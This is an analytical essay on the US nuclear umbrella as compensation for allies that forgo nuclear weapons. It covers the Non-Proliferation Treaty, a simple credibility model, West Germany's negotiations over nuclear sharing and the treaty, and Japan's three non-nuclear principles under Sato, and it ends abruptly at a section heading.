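# Extended nuclear deterrence as compensation for allies that forgo nuclear weapons

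## How extended deterrence works and what was exchanged for it

Extended deterrence is a threat by one state to retaliate for an attack on another. When the threat includes nuclear weapons, it is commonly called the nuclear umbrella, and the nuclear-armed state that makes it is called the guarantor. During the Cold War, the United States extended its umbrella to its NATO allies, Japan, South Korea and Australia, while the Soviet Union made its own promises to the states in its bloc. Both powers expected the allies they protected to go without nuclear weapons, though Britain and France built them anyway. The American arrangement still exists, and Gasser (2025), in *Toward a New Strategic Approach to U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, puts the network of alliances and defence relationships at more than 30 countries.

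Promises of protection vary widely in strength, as the New Statesman (2025) noted when European governments were discussing what they might offer Ukraine. A security guarantee commits the guarantor to defend another state, usually in an alliance treaty. A security assurance is a weaker promise, such as to respect a state's borders, to consult if someone threatens it, or not to use nuclear weapons against it, with no duty to fight on its behalf. Confusingly, American strategists also use "assurance" to mean keeping a treaty ally confident, as Stover does in *Effective Assurance*. "Reassurance" is a clearer word for that.

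The exchange also served the guarantor's interests. According to Gasser, American policy aimed to keep adversaries from attacking allies whose safety mattered to the United States and to keep those allies from building nuclear weapons. She reports that in 1963 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara warned President Kennedy that the number of nuclear powers might triple in ten years and quintuple in fifteen. Washington also worried that an ally with its own nuclear weapons might start a war that Americans would then have to fight. Under a nuclear umbrella, the guarantor keeps control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

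### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The allies formalized their side of the exchange in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and has been in force since 1970. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China meet that definition. Any other state that joins does so as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

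Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, non-nuclear states promise not to make nuclear weapons, not to accept them or control over them from anyone, and not to seek help in making them. They also accept International Atomic Energy Agency checks, called safeguards, on all nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. The nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over weapons or control of them and not to help anyone else acquire them. Washington and Moscow negotiated the wording so that it did not bar them from keeping their own weapons on allied soil. Every party keeps the right to civil nuclear energy, and those with the technology undertake to share it. Every party also undertakes to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. A state may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests.

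The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige anyone to defend a state that forgoes nuclear weapons. Where such a promise exists, it is in a separate alliance treaty. Defenders of the Non-Proliferation Treaty cite these guarantees to justify a rule that looks unequal, since it lets five states keep weapons it forbids to everyone else. They argue that a state loses little security by abstaining if another state's arsenal protects it, and that everyone gains from having fewer arsenals that could start a war or fall into the wrong hands. Gasser argues along these lines and quotes the American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022, which credits the nuclear umbrella with letting allies "remain secure without acquiring nuclear weapons on their own". This argument does not justify the whole treaty, because most of the states that signed it have no guarantor. They received civil nuclear technology and a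 promise of negotiations on disarmament instead.

### Why a small chance of retaliation can be enough

Hardly anyone doubts that a state would retaliate if its own cities were destroyed. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Gasser quotes, called the threat to do so "inherently credible, even if unspoken", but a state has to work to make its threats on behalf of other countries credible. Once the Soviet Union could strike American cities, keeping the promise to defend Europe meant putting those cities at risk. The French president Charles de Gaulle was the most famous of those who doubted that an American president would do it. Desmaele and Cooper (2026), in *A hole in the nuclear umbrella?*, regard this doubt as a structural feature of extended deterrence that would remain under any president. They recall that a top adviser to Kennedy and Johnson called extended deterrence a "cosmic bluff".

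Yet a promise that is probably a bluff can still deter. Write p for the chance that the guarantor responds, C for what the attacker would lose if it did, and G for what the attacker stands to gain. The threat deters when

p × C > G

A hypothetical example shows how small p can be and still deter an attack. Suppose the attacker values a piece of allied territory at 20 units and would lose 1,000 units in a nuclear response. Any p above 2 per cent is then enough. At 5 per cent the expected loss is 50 units, so a calculating attacker does not attack even though it sees a 95 per cent chance that the guarantor will back down. If the guarantor had no nuclear weapons and the attacker would lose only 40 units in a response, p would have to exceed 50 per cent.

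Freedman (2025), in *Europe's Nuclear Deterrent*, describes the Cold War similarly, using Schelling's phrase "threat that leaves something to chance". Nobody could be certain that the United States would respond to a Soviet attack with nuclear weapons. The allies had reason to doubt it, but Moscow feared it enough to be careful.

The p that matters is the attacker's own estimate of the chance of a nuclear response, which the guarantor can influence but not set. That estimate also falls as the prize gets smaller. A chance of just over one in a thousand would be enough to deter an attack on a border village worth 1 unit, but an attacker may doubt that the risk of nuclear war over a village is even that high. This is roughly the problem of what strategists call the grey zone. *Healey is Wrong* (Santoro and Glosserman, 2016) lists examples from the preceding years: North Korean shelling of a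 South Korean island, Chinese ships in Japanese waters, and Russian subversion in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine had no American guarantee, but South Korea and Japan did, and it did not stop provocations on that scale.

### Why the ally wants more than the attacker needs

Denis Healey, Britain's defence minister in the later 1960s, held that it takes only 5 per cent credibility of American retaliation to deter the Russians, but 95 per cent to reassure the Europeans. He did not base these figures on any measurement. People now call the remark the Healey theorem, and Gasser traces its wording to page 243 of Healey's memoir, *The Time of My Life* (1989).

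A 5 per cent chance of retaliation keeps the ally safe if it deters the attack, but the ally may want a higher chance because it cannot check the other numbers in the calculation. If the attacker in the example secretly values the territory at 60 units rather than 20, the threshold rises to 6 per cent and the same guarantee fails. War can also begin by accident or misjudgement, without anyone making the calculation, and an ally with a 5 per cent guarantee then has a 95 per cent chance of facing the war without the promised response. A weapons programme also takes years, so an ally deciding whether to forgo one has to guess at p under leaders who have not yet been elected.

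Santoro and Glosserman argued in 2016 that Healey's remark was no longer true. They wrote that allies believed Washington would fight for them and doubted only that Beijing, Moscow and Pyongyang believed it. They quote a Japanese participant in a discussion on strategy who was confident that the United States would retaliate for a North Korean attack, but objected that he would be dead by then. His objection is fair, because an ally wants the attack prevented, and retaliation comes too late to be worth much. The claim that allies were reassured is now harder to defend, at least in Europe. Ten years later, Desmaele and Cooper describe doubts intensified by American threats towards Greenland and accommodation of Moscow over Ukraine.

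Whether a guarantee deters the attacker is a separate question from whether it reassures the ally. Neither answer establishes whether the guarantee is the reason the ally has no nuclear weapons.

### The ally's choice

For that, one has to look at what the ally was choosing between. Put as a comparison, it does better to stay non-nuclear when

risk that remains under protection + cost of dependence

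is smaller than

risk that remains with its own arsenal + money + sanctions + danger of preventive attack + possible loss of the alliance.

One risk for a protected ally is abandonment, in which the guarantor fails to come to its aid when needed. Stover, drawing on the political scientist Glenn Snyder, pairs this with entrapment, in which the ally is dragged into a war it has little interest in. Staying close to the guarantor makes abandonment less likely but entrapment more likely. Dependence also burdens the ally even if the guarantor is entirely reliable, because the ally has to keep it content.

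However, an ally's own arsenal would not eliminate the remaining risk. Gasser thinks that most allies' arsenals would have been small and perhaps not much of a deterrent. Freedman is less dismissive of small forces, since a few warheads can do catastrophic damage. He cites the French analyst Bruno Tertrais for the view that a European power's threat may be more believable than a distant protector's. If a neighbour's threat is more believable, a threat from the state under attack should be more believable still. But an arsenal takes time to build, and it offers no protection until it works. During that time, an adversary has the most reason to strike first, and sanctions or a guarantor's departure would hurt most.

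An ally can decide to forgo nuclear weapons without trusting its guarantor much. Freedman argues that the rest of Western Europe did not follow France because the other governments doubted the American guarantee would ever be tested and thought weapons of their own would cost too much. He puts less weight on their confidence that the Americans would have used nuclear weapons for them. If he is right, the risk of relying on American protection was low because an attack seemed unlikely. The guarantee may have helped make it unlikely, but so may the Soviet Union's reluctance to go to war, and an ally's restraint alone cannot show which mattered.

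### How guarantors make the promise believable

If an ally is attacked, the guarantor must weigh the ally's value and its own reputation against the damage it would suffer by responding. Most methods of raising p either increase the guarantor's stake in the ally and its reputation or reduce the damage it expects.

A treaty is the least demanding way for a guarantor to make its promise credible. It makes desertion public and gives every other ally a reason to watch. Stationing troops on allied soil is a stronger commitment, because an invader cannot avoid killing some of them and so attacks the guarantor too. *NATO 3.0*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI on Washington's review of its forces in Europe, argues that cuts to conventional forces are at odds with claims that the nuclear promise is unaffected.

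Forward-based nuclear weapons add a danger that nobody fully controls. Desmaele and Cooper write that the United States had more than 7,000 warheads in Europe at the peak, many of them short-range battlefield weapons in West Germany, so Soviet leaders had to consider that a small tank incursion could escalate into nuclear war. Desmaele and Cooper think this probably both strengthened deterrence and made any actual crisis more dangerous.

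Joint planning gives allies a say in the decision. In the 1960s NATO set up a Nuclear Planning Group to do this and adopted the strategy of flexible response, which Healey described in a WGBH interview as his compromise between McNamara and the Germans. McNamara wanted to defend Europe without nuclear weapons, and the Germans wanted to keep the threat of massive retaliation. Under the compromise, NATO would fight conventionally until it was in danger of being overrun, then introduce nuclear weapons in stages, giving the Russians a chance to stop at each one. In the inequality, this lowers C and raises p. Using the same invented numbers, a limited strike that inflicts a loss of 200 units on the attacker and has a 30 per cent chance of happening carries an expected loss of 60, against 50 for the all-out response at 5 per cent. But the war would have to stay limited, which Desmaele and Cooper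 doubt anyone could ensure, and even a limited nuclear war would be fought in the allies' own countries.

Finally, a guarantor could reduce what it stands to lose by destroying enemy missiles before launch or shooting them down afterwards, but neither approach has resolved doubts about its promise. Freedman argues that no weapons programme could fix the problem so long as the Soviet Union could retaliate after an American attack. Desmaele and Cooper call it implausible that a missile defence would be good enough to remove the guarantor's hesitation.

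Political scientists divide these measures by when the burden falls on the guarantor. A treaty ties the guarantor's hands because it is easy to sign but damaging to break, which affects the guarantor's decision when an attack comes. A deployment is a sunk cost. It shows that the guarantor cared enough to spend the money, but that money is gone whether or not the guarantor defends its ally, so it can still decide to stay out. Soldiers abroad do some of both, since the money for their barracks is already spent, while casualties in an attack could still affect the guarantor's decision. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser, whose findings Gasser reports, concluded that defence pacts with nuclear states deterred attackers, while nuclear deployments on allied soil added no further deterrence. Their finding concerns only attackers, and deployments may still reassure allies.

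### Payment or lever

The guarantee can be interpreted as compensation for the ally's restraint, because protection lowered the ally's risk enough that a bomb was no longer worth having. It can also be interpreted as leverage, because the ally had come to depend on the guarantor, which could threaten to reduce or end its protection unless the ally stopped its weapons programme. This second mechanism, called alliance coercion, relies on the last item in the ally's comparison, the possible loss of the alliance.

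If the guarantee was compensation, allies should lose interest in nuclear weapons as protection grows firmer and regain it when the guarantor withdraws troops. If it was leverage, we should find allies that started weapons programmes under its protection and stopped after the guarantor threatened to withdraw it. The same ally could fit the first explanation in one decade and the second in the next, and some may fit neither because they never wanted nuclear weapons.

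The threat to withdraw protection also has a credibility problem. Gasser lists bases, intelligence, arms sales and influence among the benefits the United States gets from its alliances. It would put these at risk by leaving them, so an ally may reasonably wonder whether it would. If the guarantor does make the threat convincing, the ally learns that its protection is conditional. That lowers the ally's estimate of p and strengthens the case for the weapons the guarantor wants stopped.

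## West Germany: restraint under NATO protection

West Germany's case suggests that protection alone may not satisfy an ally. The United States gave it a treaty guarantee, hundreds of thousands of troops and nuclear weapons stationed on its soil, yet its leaders sought a share in nuclear weapons until the mid-1960s and then resisted renouncing them permanently. The National Security Archive's *West German Conservatives Feared Signing NPT Would Leave the Federal Republic "Defenseless"* reports a 1966 American intelligence estimate that the country could produce enough fissile material for a weapon within two years. West Germany never built one, and scholars still disagree about why.

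### A pledge with gaps

In the autumn of 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that West Germany would not manufacture nuclear weapons on its territory. *The Long Shadow of the Past* (2024) describes this promise as a precondition for West German rearmament and entry into NATO. The promise did not bar the government from acquiring nuclear weapons from another country or helping to produce them abroad.

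Kennedy was uneasy about the pledge for most of his presidency. The National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question* records that in November 1961 he asked Adenauer whether he still stood by it. Fifteen months later, in *President Kennedy to Honorable William Tyler*, a memorandum to his officials, Kennedy (1963) still doubted that Bonn would keep it.

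Bonn had already tried to pursue nuclear weapons through another country. In October 1957 the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, showed that Soviet rockets would soon be able to reach American cities. The next month, the defence ministers of France, West Germany and Italy signed a secret protocol on developing weapons together, including nuclear ones. In April 1958 they agreed to share the cost of a uranium enrichment plant at Pierrelatte in southern France. De Gaulle ended the arrangement after he returned to power that June, because he wanted a French bomb under French control. It is unclear whether the Germans would have received warheads under the arrangement, but work in France would not have violated the wording of the 1954 pledge.

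The US government was not yet sure what it wanted from West Germany. According to the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*, President Eisenhower did not object to a West German bomb because he believed in facing "one main enemy at a time". Van Hooft (2026) adds in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* that Eisenhower thought nuclear-armed allies would let him bring American troops home. American law prevented him from simply handing weapons over, and doing so would have horrified most European governments.

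In December 1957, NATO's leaders settled on a more limited arrangement, now called nuclear sharing, under which stocks of American warheads would be kept in Europe for allied forces to use. The host country owned the aircraft, artillery or missiles and trained the crews, while Americans kept custody of the warheads. West German soldiers were soon training for nuclear missions, but allied crews could arm their weapons only after the American president had released the warheads in a war.

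### The fleet that never sailed

The Kennedy administration thought Bonn would eventually want more than this, and it took up a plan that Eisenhower's officials had put to NATO in December 1960. It called for a Multilateral Force (MLF), a nuclear-armed fleet that several NATO countries would jointly own and pay for. In the version Kennedy chose in February 1963, the missiles would be on surface ships with multinational crews, under NATO's supreme commander, who is always an American. The United States would keep a veto over firing them.

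Kennedy told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that one reason for the fleet was to make it harder for the Germans to press for their own nuclear weapons. He also warned the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that if the plan failed, the Germans might turn to a partly secret arrangement with France, or eventually to a bomb of their own.

The Soviets expected the fleet to have the opposite effect. The diplomat Georgi Kornienko argued that it would expose West Germany to "the nuclear disease", since contact with the weapons would make the country want them. Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin thought West Germany would first try to replace unanimous decisions in the force with majority voting, which would remove the American veto. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) cites an American record of his concern from April 1963.

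The allies did not much like the fleet either. France opposed a plan that would strengthen American leadership of NATO, and Britain was uncomfortable with German access to nuclear weapons in peacetime. Ludwig Erhard, who had succeeded Adenauer, made things worse in the autumn of 1964 by saying publicly that Bonn and Washington would share nuclear weapons between themselves if NATO could not agree. President Johnson warned him not to pursue a two-country arrangement. In December Johnson ordered his officials to stop pressing allies on the fleet and leaked the order so that Moscow would believe it.

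Britain then proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force that would include its own bombers and submarines. Johnson saw that no version would satisfy both the Germans and the British, so he could let both plans die. Franz Josef Strauss, a former West German defence minister, joked that a fleet nobody had built had torpedoed one that had never sailed. By September 1966 Erhard had told Johnson that nobody expected a "hardware solution" any longer, so long as Germans knew what say they would have in nuclear strategy.

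West Germany took part in NATO's nuclear planning through the Nuclear Planning Group. In mid-1965, US defence secretary Robert McNamara proposed that a small committee of defence ministers discuss how NATO would use nuclear weapons. A working group that included West Germany began in February 1966 by discussing the Soviet threat, the available forces and the likely outcomes of a nuclear war. NATO made the group permanent that December and gave West Germany a permanent seat alongside the United States and Britain. American officials called this arrangement "software" because membership let countries see and influence the plans but gave them no warheads or power to fire any. According to the Wilson Center's *The Persistent Legacy*, Bonn had a certain voice in NATO's nuclear affairs, while German control remained out of the question.

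### Writing the treaty around nuclear sharing

The end of the fleet removed the main obstacle to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but American officials worried that the treaty might outlaw NATO's existing arrangements. In September 1965 Moscow had proposed denying non-nuclear states any right to take part in the "ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons. Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff thought this would prohibit nuclear sharing unless the two sides agreed otherwise, but he guessed that the Soviets might drop the language if Washington gave up the fleet.

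His guess proved right. In late September 1966 Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Gromyko set up a small group in New York to write Articles I and II together. Over about a week the Soviets dropped their wording on "participation" in nuclear arrangements, on "access" to weapons, on information for training, and on placing weapons in allied territory. In return they got a ban on transferring weapons through a group of states, which ruled out the Multilateral Force. PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025), a Russian account, calls the result a "double compromise" because the American position was already a compromise between Washington and its allies.

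Article I bars handing over nuclear weapons and Article II bars accepting them, so the legality of nuclear sharing depends on what counts as a weapon, what counts as a transfer, and when. Washington gave its allies written answers in April 1967, which Alberque reprints:

- The articles deal with bombs and warheads. A non-nuclear ally may own the aircraft or missile that would carry one.
- Allies may consult and plan together on nuclear defence, as long as nobody transfers weapons or control over them.
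- The United States may keep its own weapons on allied territory, because it does not transfer them unless there is a decision to go to war. At that point "the treaty would no longer be controlling".

The last answer matters most. In wartime an American officer might hand a bomb to a German crew, which would plainly be a transfer in peacetime. Under the American reading, the treaty would stop applying before the handover, so the handover would not violate it.

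### What Bonn heard about a European force

West German politicians cared at least as much about whether Europe might one day have its own nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *Draft Articles of Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967) shows that William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, discussed this with the West German ambassador, Heinrich Knappstein, on 13 January 1967. Under the written answer that followed in April, a new federated European state that included Britain or France could inherit that country's nuclear weapons, but only if the new state controlled its own defence and the foreign policy that affected its security. Anything short of a state, such as a joint fleet run by a committee of governments, could not receive or own nuclear weapons.

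So the treaty left open the possibility of a European bomb, but only in a form that no government was close to achieving. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, American intelligence officials estimated that 70 West German deputies objected on these grounds. One opponent called the treaty a "super-Yalta", after the 1945 conference where the wartime allies discussed Germany's future without any Germans present. Willy Brandt, the Social Democratic foreign minister, was unbothered and told reporters that a united Europe would not be bound by promises that countries had made before it existed.

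Moscow never publicly endorsed any of these readings. Foster gave the answers to his Soviet counterpart on 28 April 1967. The Soviets took them without comment, and their later statements in the Geneva talks did not mention NATO. Washington had hoped for this silence. Rusk had pointed out that if the Soviets openly contradicted the American interpretation, German and Italian opponents would have a pretext for rejecting the treaty. PIR Center writes that the Soviet Union still thought nuclear sharing violated at least the spirit of the treaty, but muted its criticism.

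### Signature in 1969, ratification in 1975

Even with these assurances, Bonn was reluctant to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An American briefing paper from April 1967, the National Security Archive's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), attributed its objections to an unspoken concern about permanently giving up access to nuclear weapons without some prospect that Moscow would stop blocking reunification. Bonn saw little benefit for itself in the treaty but knew that the international pressure to sign would be enormous.

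Conservatives feared that signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty would leave the country "defenseless" against Moscow. The American ambassador, George McGhee, replied that the American deployments made West Germany "actually the third largest nuclear country in the world". That may have reassured nervous Germans, but it was awkward for anyone defending nuclear sharing as compatible with non-proliferation.

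Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger, a Christian Democrat, never approved the treaty. Brandt replaced him in October 1969, and his government signed it in November. Rühle (2026) writes in *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence* that Bonn made its signature contingent on continued American extended deterrence. This was the closest West Germany came to putting the exchange in writing, although it set the condition itself and the treaty contains no such condition. West Germany did not ratify the treaty until 1975.

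### The charge that sharing breaches the treaty

For decades the Soviet Union, and then Russia, mostly did not raise the issue. According to Alberque, Russia first accused NATO of a breach in the treaty's meetings in 2014 and repeated the charge at the 2015 review conference. It argued that the United States violates Article I, and its allies Article II, when soldiers from non-nuclear countries train to use nuclear weapons and take part in planning. China makes a similar complaint. According to van Hooft, both governments argue that releasing the weapons in wartime would turn several non-nuclear allies into nuclear-armed states.

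NATO's defenders cite the treaty's negotiating history. Alberque, who was working at NATO when he wrote his study, argues that Washington and Moscow chose the wording of both articles so that nuclear sharing could continue. Pacific Forum (2025) relies on his research in its response to a Chinese report, which it accuses of repeating debunked claims from an anti-nuclear paper published in 2000. Van Hooft adds that allies have no operational control over the weapons in peacetime.

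This reply is strong against Russia. The Soviets knew about NATO's stockpile and gave up language that would have banned it, and in return they got the end of the Multilateral Force. Russia now has its own sharing arrangement with Belarus, and the Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* treats the legality of that arrangement and NATO's as one unresolved problem.

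The reply is weaker against other governments. Neither article contains an exception for war. The exception comes from an American interpretation and from private talks in which, according to the American record, both sides accepted that "all bets are off" in a general war. A British minister, Fred Mulley, told Parliament in July 1968 that the treaty would not operate once there was a decision to go to war (Hansard 1968). The American answers entered the Congressional record the next day. But the treaty had opened for signature on 1 July, so the first governments to sign did so before either statement. They could have read about NATO's stockpile in the newspapers, but that doesn't mean they agreed that the treaty would lapse in a war. China has weaker grounds to object, since the interpretation had been public for over twenty years when it joined in 1992.

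### Did American threats keep West Germany non-nuclear?

*Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy 2015) argues that protection alone was not enough to keep West Germany from seeking nuclear weapons. An ally on the front line can never be certain that its guarantor will stay for another ten years, so it has reason to want both the guarantee and a bomb. To prevent this, the guarantor has to threaten to withdraw its protection if the ally pursues a bomb and promise to stay if it does not. The threat works better the more the ally depends on the guarantor's army, and few allies depended on the US army more than West Germany did.

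The most striking evidence for this view is a British record from September 1962, in which Kennedy told Peter Thorneycroft, Britain's defence minister, that if Germany began a nuclear weapons programme the United States would have to reconsider keeping forces in Europe and "might even have to 'haul out'". The record does not by itself show that anyone in the West German government heard this warning. But that government certainly felt American pressure a few months later. When Adenauer signed a friendship treaty with de Gaulle in January 1963, the United States made its anger plain, and the West German parliament ratified the treaty only after adding a preamble that reaffirmed the alliance with the United States. In February the defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, assured Kennedy that West Germany would undertake no nuclear "adventures", alone or with the French.

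However, American officials could not find a weapons programme for these threats to stop. The embassy in Bonn reported in July 1962 that there was no deliberate intention to start one, although some leaders had the possibility "at back of their minds". A National Intelligence Estimate of June 1963 found no indications of a plan for an independent capability. De Gaulle had ended the most serious joint project five years earlier. Gerzhoy could answer, correctly, that an effective threat prevents a programme from starting, but the records would look much the same if Bonn had never intended to start one.

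Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, accepts that Bonn was interested in nuclear weapons and that American pressure made it back away, but he finds the account of what reassures an ally less convincing. Bonn began considering nuclear weapons again after Johnson abandoned the Multilateral Force, even though the troops stayed, which suggests that troops and consultation were not enough to reassure it. Miller also asks why an ally would start seeking nuclear weapons if it could foresee the threat. He suggests that Washington had no credible reputation for punishing proliferators until the 1970s, so Bonn may not have expected such harsh treatment.

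The political scientist Alexander Lanoszka gives coercion a smaller role, according to HCSS's *Paul van Hooft contributes to H-Diplo roundtable on Alexander Lanoszka's Atomic Assurance*. He treats West Germany as one of his main cases and thinks American conventional forces in the region mattered more for reassurance. His view is partly compatible with Gerzhoy's, because an ally reassured by foreign troops will also be frightened by talk of removing them.

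### A European settlement

Trachtenberg (1999), in *A constructed peace*, treats the same pressure as part of a larger bargain. On his account, a settlement had taken shape by 1963, although nobody signed it as such. West Germany would have no nuclear weapons, American troops would stay in Europe to protect it, and the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone. German restraint addressed the main Soviet fear, and the American troops compensated West Germany for forgoing nuclear weapons.

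Soviet records support part of this. In October 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his allies that he would not oppose NATO's nuclear sharing if a non-proliferation agreement bound West Germany. Kennedy's remark to Gromyko about the purpose of the Multilateral Force shows that their governments were discussing the German bomb as a shared problem. The settlement also helps explain why American troops stayed despite Eisenhower's hope of bringing them home. If they had left, Bonn would have had a much stronger argument for a bomb.

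*Stuck Onshore* (2024) gives another reason why the Americans stayed. West Germany was exposed to a Soviet preventive attack, and European allies who understood this did what they could to frustrate American plans for making Europe defend itself. This exposure would also have made a bomb programme dangerous, since the Soviets could have attacked before it produced a weapon. That risk alone might have made a sensible chancellor hesitate, even without an American threat.

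Trachtenberg's explanation is weakest for the years after 1963, when several of the people involved still treated West Germany's nuclear status as unsettled. Erhard was still asking for a nuclear role in 1964. In January 1966 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to Johnson that Bonn's obvious final goal was to possess nuclear weapons, and Kiesinger was still refusing the treaty in 1969. Trachtenberg also has to infer much of the bargain from behaviour, including the link between Soviet fears of a German bomb and the crises over Berlin.

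### German reasons for restraint

In the late 1950s a large West German protest movement, Kampf dem Atomtod ("fight atomic death"), campaigned against American nuclear forces on German soil. It did not stop their deployment, so it is hard to credit it with preventing a West German bomb. But it did show that a national nuclear programme would have faced strong opposition at home as well as abroad.

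Some of West Germany's interest in nuclear weapons was also about bargaining and international standing. Rühle says Bonn resisted the treaty because it feared second-class status, and the American briefing paper of 1967 describes a wish to keep something to bargain with for reunification. A government with these motives could refuse to sign without planning to build weapons. This explanation fits the intelligence reports from the early 1960s rather well, but it fits the project with France and Italy less well, because an enrichment plant is a large expense for these purposes alone.

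Domestic politics explains West Germany's signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty better than American threats do. The country depended on American troops as much in the summer of 1969 as in November, when it signed, and President Nixon had told his officials in February not to press Bonn to sign. Between the summer and November, Willy Brandt replaced Kurt Kiesinger as chancellor. Brandt wanted better relations with Moscow and Eastern Europe, and keeping a nuclear option that frightened them would have got in the way. The guarantee still mattered, because Brandt's government made it a condition of signing, but it had also been available to Kiesinger, who did not sign.

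The conservative chancellors before Brandt wanted to keep the nuclear option open but still did not build a weapon. Brandt's priorities cannot explain their restraint. Dependence on American troops and fear of a Soviet attack explain it better, and explicit American threats probably added to both. The guarantee was therefore a large part of why West Germany stayed non-nuclear, though more because Bonn could not risk losing it than because it was satisfied with the guarantee.

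### Germany's position in 2026

Germany still takes part in nuclear sharing. In 2022, just after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it ordered American F-35 fighters to replace the ageing Tornados assigned to carry American nuclear bombs. Van Hooft doubts the bombs' military value because an aircraft has to get through Russian air defences to drop them, though he thinks the stealthy F-35 helps somewhat. The purchase shows that Berlin expects to stay in the arrangement for decades.

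The law is much tighter than it was in 1954. In the Two-Plus-Four Treaty of 1990, which settled the terms of reunification, the two German states reaffirmed their renunciation of making, possessing or controlling nuclear weapons and declared that united Germany would abide by it. This closes the gap in Adenauer's 1954 pledge, because the renunciation also covers German weapons built abroad, for example in France. A volume from the German Historical Institute calls the renunciation probably the most important precondition for international recognition of unification. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1990 treaty has no withdrawal clause.

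Public debate about a German weapon has nonetheless returned more than once. Kühn and Volpe (2017) argued against one in *Keine Atombombe, Bitte* after Donald Trump's first election revived the idea. Doubts about American protection are greater now that the 2026 US National Defense Strategy leaves Europe's conventional defence mainly to Europeans. Chancellor Friedrich Merz's government says it will keep to Germany's treaty obligations and is not seeking a national weapon. It has instead turned to France, which offered European allies a larger part in its deterrent in March 2026. The government presents this cooperation as an addition to American protection.

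A future German government that wanted a bomb would have to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and break or renegotiate the 1990 settlement with the United States, Russia, Britain and France. It would then have to get through the years before the weapon worked, the same problem Adenauer faced.

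## Japan: the nuclear umbrella and the three non-nuclear principles

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964, during the Tokyo Olympics. Japan's 1960 security treaty with the United States already committed the Americans to act against an armed attack on territory under Japanese administration, but it did not mention nuclear weapons. Eisaku Sato, who became prime minister that November, had to find out whether the commitment covered an attack by a nuclear-armed China.

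### What Sato asked for and what Johnson promised

Sato later won the Nobel Peace Prize for his non-nuclear policy, but in December 1964 he privately told the American ambassador, Edwin Reischauer, that it was only common sense to have nuclear weapons if the other side had them. He added that the Japanese public was not ready for the idea.

Sato was more careful in Washington two weeks later. According to Japanese records described in The Japan Times' *Stick to nonnuclear policy* (2008), he told his hosts that Japan could build a nuclear weapon but was not interested in having one. When he asked for a promise of nuclear protection, President Johnson replied, "You have my assurance." The next day Sato told Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that if China and Japan went to war, he expected the United States to retaliate immediately with nuclear weapons, and suggested it could do so from the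 sea.

Johnson was much less explicit in public. In The American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement Following Meetings With the Prime Minister of Japan* (1965), he reaffirmed the commitment to defend Japan against any armed attack from outside, without singling out nuclear attack. Beijing could guess what that meant, but the Japanese public learned only decades later how explicit the private exchange had been.

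Sato asked for the promise again in November 1967. The U.S. State Department's *106. Memorandum of Conversation* records that he said that the emperor had stressed Japan's security to him before he left Tokyo, and that China might soon be able to threaten Japan with a nuclear attack. Johnson said the United States would carry out its commitment as long as he was president, which turned out to be another 14 months. He then reminded Sato of the trouble the United States was having under its Southeast Asian defence treaty, a reference to Vietnam.

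Most of the meeting was about money. Johnson wanted Japan to buy $500 million of American securities, the same amount he was asking of West Germany, and to put $200 million into a development fund for Asia. Sato offered to buy $300 million of the securities and said the government would study the rest, but Johnson told him to do it rather than study it.

Sato told McNamara that the nuclear umbrella protected Japan well and that Japan had no intention of making nuclear weapons. McNamara replied, according to the U.S. State Department's *104. Memorandum of Conversation*, that American promises to respond to nuclear blackmail carried an unwritten assumption that Japan would permit the use of bases. He was thinking of Okinawa, which the United States had governed since the war and Japan wanted back. He said American operations there might eventually require nuclear weapons on the island.

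### Three principles and four pillars

In December 1967, Sato told a parliamentary committee that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or permit their introduction into the country. Parliament backed these three non-nuclear principles in resolutions, first in 1971, but never made them law, so a cabinet can reinterpret them without passing a bill.

In January 1968 Sato made the three non-nuclear principles one of the four "pillars" of a wider policy. The other three were nuclear disarmament, the peaceful use of nuclear power and reliance on American nuclear deterrence. Japan's case is relevant to the exchange of protection for restraint because Sato publicly gave up nuclear weapons and, in the same policy, claimed the protection of America's.

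The third principle was awkward for Sato because it limited what the United States could do to protect Japan. The Japan Times' *Peace prize winner Sato called nonnuclear policy nonsense* (2000) cites a declassified telegram showing that he called the principles "nonsense" in a farewell talk with the American ambassador, U. Alexis Johnson, in January 1969. His advisers had also wanted more flexibility. Kishi's *Deliberations on Japanese Nuclear Policy During the Sato Administration* (2018) describes a report that two of them probably handed to Sato in March 1967, which recommended reviewing existing policy in case Japan needed American nuclear weapons on its territory.

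That report was one of at least 17 on nuclear policy that the Cabinet Research Office, a small intelligence agency, collected between 1963 and 1970. An earlier one, by the political scientist Kei Wakaizumi, reached Sato's office six weeks before he met Johnson. Wakaizumi accepted that there was a logical case for a Japanese bomb but rejected the idea because a force that could survive a Chinese or Soviet attack would cost more than Japan could afford, and both the public and Washington would oppose it. He wanted firmer confirmation of the umbrella instead. Kishi finds it hard to believe that Wakaizumi's report did not influence Sato, though he has no direct proof.

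### The study of 1968–70

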